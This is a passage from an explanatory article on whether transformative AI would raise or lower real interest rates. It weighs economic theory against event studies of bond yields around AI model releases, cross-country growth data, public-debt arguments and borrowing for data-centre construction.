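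This is a good answer to the claim that income disappears, but it doesn't settle what happens to interest rates. Suppose owners receive the lost wages and want to save most of them. Total spending then holds up only if somebody borrows and spends those savings, for instance to build data centres. If too few borrowers are willing to do so at the current interest rate, the rate has to fall. A lower safe rate can therefore prevent the collapse, though central banks have limited room to cut once rates are near zero.

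Halperin nevertheless said that GDP growth of 10% or more "would certainly push up interest rates a lot", the opposite of Maresca's result for growth of 11%. The disagreement depends on whether the winners' gains are redistributed to everyone else. Halperin described the economist's ideal policy as taxing those who gain from AI and redistributing the money until an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. If people in the two-group economy expected transfers that made everyone's consumption grow equally, the safe rate would be 7.2% even if owners couldn't borrow.

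Halperin also considered inequality between countries. Cheap labour might make poor countries slower to buy robots, so AI could speed up growth in the United States much more than elsewhere. Faster growth would raise American interest rates and, because investors move money across borders, rates would also rise in countries that had gained little. This might cause debt crises like those in Latin America in the 1980s. The argument assumes that Americans respond to their good prospects by borrowing more or saving less. If they did neither, while worried savers abroad bought more US government bonds, American yields could fall.

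## What bond yields show

Theory does not settle whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates, so economists have looked at data. They have compared growth with real interest rates in many countries and examined how US bond yields change when AI companies release new models.

### Growth and real rates across countries

Most earlier researchers estimated real rates by taking ordinary bond yields and subtracting a forecast based on past inflation, which goes wrong whenever inflation changes course. Chow and colleagues instead used yields on inflation-linked bonds where a country has them. For the wider group of up to 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation predictions from ordinary ten-year yields. In both cases, they also subtracted an estimate of the government's default risk.

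In every estimate Chow and colleagues report, higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. One extra point of expected ten-year GDP growth went with a real rate 0.60 points higher on inflation-linked bonds, but only 0.19 points higher on the survey-based measure. They put more weight on changes over time, because they doubt their measures of the level. When forecasters raised expected consumption growth by one point over five years, the real rate typically rose by 0.63 points on inflation-linked bonds and by 0.82 points on the survey-based measure.

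It is less clear that growth expectations cause the higher rates. Chow and colleagues planned to test this with news of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The introduction to their November 2023 paper lists the patent test among its evidence, but the section on it contains only a one-sentence description and the words "In progress".

Even a causal result for ordinary growth might not carry over to AI. Chow and colleagues excluded as outliers cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys (including them doesn't change the signs of the coefficients). Growth of 30% would be an increase of about 28 points. Wages also usually rose with output in the past, so the coefficients could have the wrong sign for AI that replaces the people who most want to save.

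### Yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi listed 30 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major new model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They tracked bond yields for 15 or 30 trading days before and after each one.

Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell around model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the original argument, yields should have risen if the releases led investors to expect transformative AI sooner. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders see models early, but not early enough to explain all of that lead if they get only a week, as the evaluator METR did with GPT-4.5.

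Some releases may have disappointed investors, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each one. It moved earlier around 17 releases, which they call "faster", and later around 13, which they call "slower".

Yields move every day, so Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to estimate how often chance would produce such falls. The permutation test compared the results with those for 5,000 random sets of dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. The time-shift test kept the release dates but moved the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This second test allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other, but it cannot use releases after early July 2025 and is less likely to detect a real effect. The table gives the p-values, which are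 the probabilities of results at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
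| 13 slower | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result for all releases together is fragile by the usual standard of 0.05. The result for the faster releases is much stronger and fails only the time-shift test with the long window.

A clear effect in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved, which is closer to a direct test. In the short window, yields on 10- to 20-year bonds tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by a larger amount, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 and a corrected p-value of 0.003. In the long window, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

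The result does not depend on any single release. Leaving out the date of GPT-4's release, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, changes little. But leaving out certain sets of two or three dates removes the statistical significance.

### How much the event study can show

The study covers only 30 events, 16 of them in 2025. Each window extends 30 trading days on either side of a release, so the windows cover nearly all of that year and overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi divide each day's movement among the releases by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. Other economic news can also move yields during a three-month window.

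Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), economists at the San Francisco Fed and Brookings, used a much narrower window of three days in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* Their list of releases was nearly the same, up to September 2025. They studied four estimates of the real rate that investors expect in the long run, after removing the extra return investors demand for holding long bonds. These estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the AI windows. The falls were spread fairly evenly over the releases, so the downward movement doesn't depend on long windows.

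But Christensen and Rudebusch also found that the same estimates had risen by about a point or more since their lows in 2020 and 2021, so the rise in real rates came on other days. The estimates also fell by 0.23 points on average in the three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings, so such falls are not unique to AI.

The event studies measure changes in yields, while Chow, Halperin and Mazlish draw their conclusion from the level. A fall of a tenth of a percentage point after a release doesn't show how strongly investors already expected transformative AI, and news between releases may have moved yields the other way. But the falls do challenge the assumption that good news about AI pushes real rates up.

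Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting pattern around releases in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several of the labs use. It is odd for AI news to move government bonds but not Nvidia's shares, although their price swings so much that a modest effect would be hard to see.

### Lower growth, or fewer extreme futures

In a representative-agent model, yields fall if the household expects slower consumption growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. With θ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Smaller drops in both could also explain the fall in yields.

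The finding that uncertainty matters little comes from comparing near and distant interest rates. Uncertainty about a lasting growth rate compounds over time, so more of it should lower distant interest rates more than near ones. Andrews and Farboodi compared rates for loans that start ten years from now and end one to ten years later, and found that the rates all fell by about the same amount. But their model assumes that uncertainty follows a bell curve, so the test could miss a growing fear of a rare disaster.

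Both estimates are hard to believe when summed over the 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, most of the 1.8% that Chow and colleagues treat as normal, and the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. A probability can't go below zero, so investors must have started with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, unless news between releases kept raising it. A risk of that size, starting ten years ahead, would add nearly two points to a 30-year real yield, but the entire yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

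There is also direct evidence that changing odds of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would be equally worthless after such an outcome, so a change in the odds alone would have moved both prices by the same proportion. But long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation in the long run.

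### Unequal gains

The fall in yields is easier to understand if households differ. In Maresca's 2026 model, good news about AI worsens the prospects of the households whose choices determine the safe interest rate. In Caballero's model, it enriches people who save much of what they gain. Andrews and Farboodi regard both as possible explanations, and neither requires investors to expect slower growth. But we cannot tell from bond yields alone whose consumption investors expect to fall, or who is saving more.

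Whether an AI model is open or closed may affect how bond yields respond to its release. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays under its developer's control. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied the releases of 23 open and 24 closed models. Long-term Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 percentage points around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the change was roughly zero.

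The inequality objection predicts this pattern if investors expect open models to spread the gains widely and closed models to concentrate them. Other explanations are possible. For example, firms might borrow to adapt and run open models themselves, which would also raise rates. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, because in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

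Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. This conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi, whose strongest results come from splitting releases this way. Björkegren's sample differs from theirs in that it stops in August 2025 and includes many more open models. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around releases that moved the forecast earlier, but the result was less statistically significant.

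### Safer government debt

Treasury yields could also fall because AI makes the US government better able to repay its debt. Hanno Lustig proposed this with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (April 2026). Faster economic growth raises tax revenue but not most government spending. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect and leaves more money to repay bondholders.

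They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion and, if fully priced in, lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. The falls they set out to explain were much smaller. In the earlier version of the event study they relied on, Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, and the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. At the estimated sensitivity, investors would need to raise their growth forecasts by only a little over 0.01 points per release to produce that fall.

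Lustig, Kung and Paron accept that growth raises real rates. They assume that in the long run the real rate rises about one for one with productivity growth. In their calculation, Treasury yields fall anyway because investors demand less compensation for the government's weak finances. If they are right, a Treasury yield is a poor measure of the safe rate in the original argument.

The price of insurance against a US default counts against this explanation. If AI news made default less likely, the insurance should get cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year cover. Ordinary Treasuries could still have become safer if the government became less likely to erode its debts through inflation, which default insurance doesn't cover. But inflation-linked bonds already protect their owners from that risk, and their yields fell too. Corporate bond yields also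 fell around the faster releases. Better public finances may explain part of the fall in ordinary Treasury yields, but they explain less of the fall in real yields.

None of these explanations easily accounts for the slower releases. If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around those releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases may only have been less good news. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 around the slower ones. Forecasters were already more than 95% confident by late 2023, so nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, and the comparison rests on only a few dates.

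### Borrowing to build data centres

While yields have fallen around releases, the construction of data centres has raised them. According to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice as high. Much of the money is borrowed, and the new long-term bonds compete with Treasuries for investors, which raises Treasury yields. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) thought that such investment, fears about inflation and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve had helped push the 30-year yield in May to its highest since 2007.

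This effect has limits. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that many of the big AI borrowers have had to pay a growing premium over Treasuries since late 2025. As their bonds become less like government debt, they compete with it less directly.

AI investment has also displaced other investment. Horwich (2026) of the Minneapolis Fed explains in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of US GDP since 2018, partly because housebuilding has weakened. High interest rates discourage housebuilding, and data centres compete with it for materials and perhaps for funds. If housing recovered while the AI boom continued, the upward pressure on rates would be much stronger.

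American households show no sign of the precautionary saving that could push rates down. Horwich reports that the personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI became widely known and is now near historic lows. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, doubts that many people expect to become richer themselves if the economy does, so few are likely to be borrowing against an AI boom. But the worried people who set the safe rate could still be saving more, even though the average saving rate is low.

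Shareholders, though, are already spending some of their gains. The S&P 500 rose by 80% between the launch of ChatGPT and late July 2026, and McKay estimates that people spend about three cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth. This adds 0.5% to 1% of GDP to consumption. The richest tenth of households own almost 90% of the shares, so much of this spending probably comes from people who were already rich. That fits Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's view that the winners from AI would want to consume more before most of the growth arrives, although they are still keeping nearly all of their gains.
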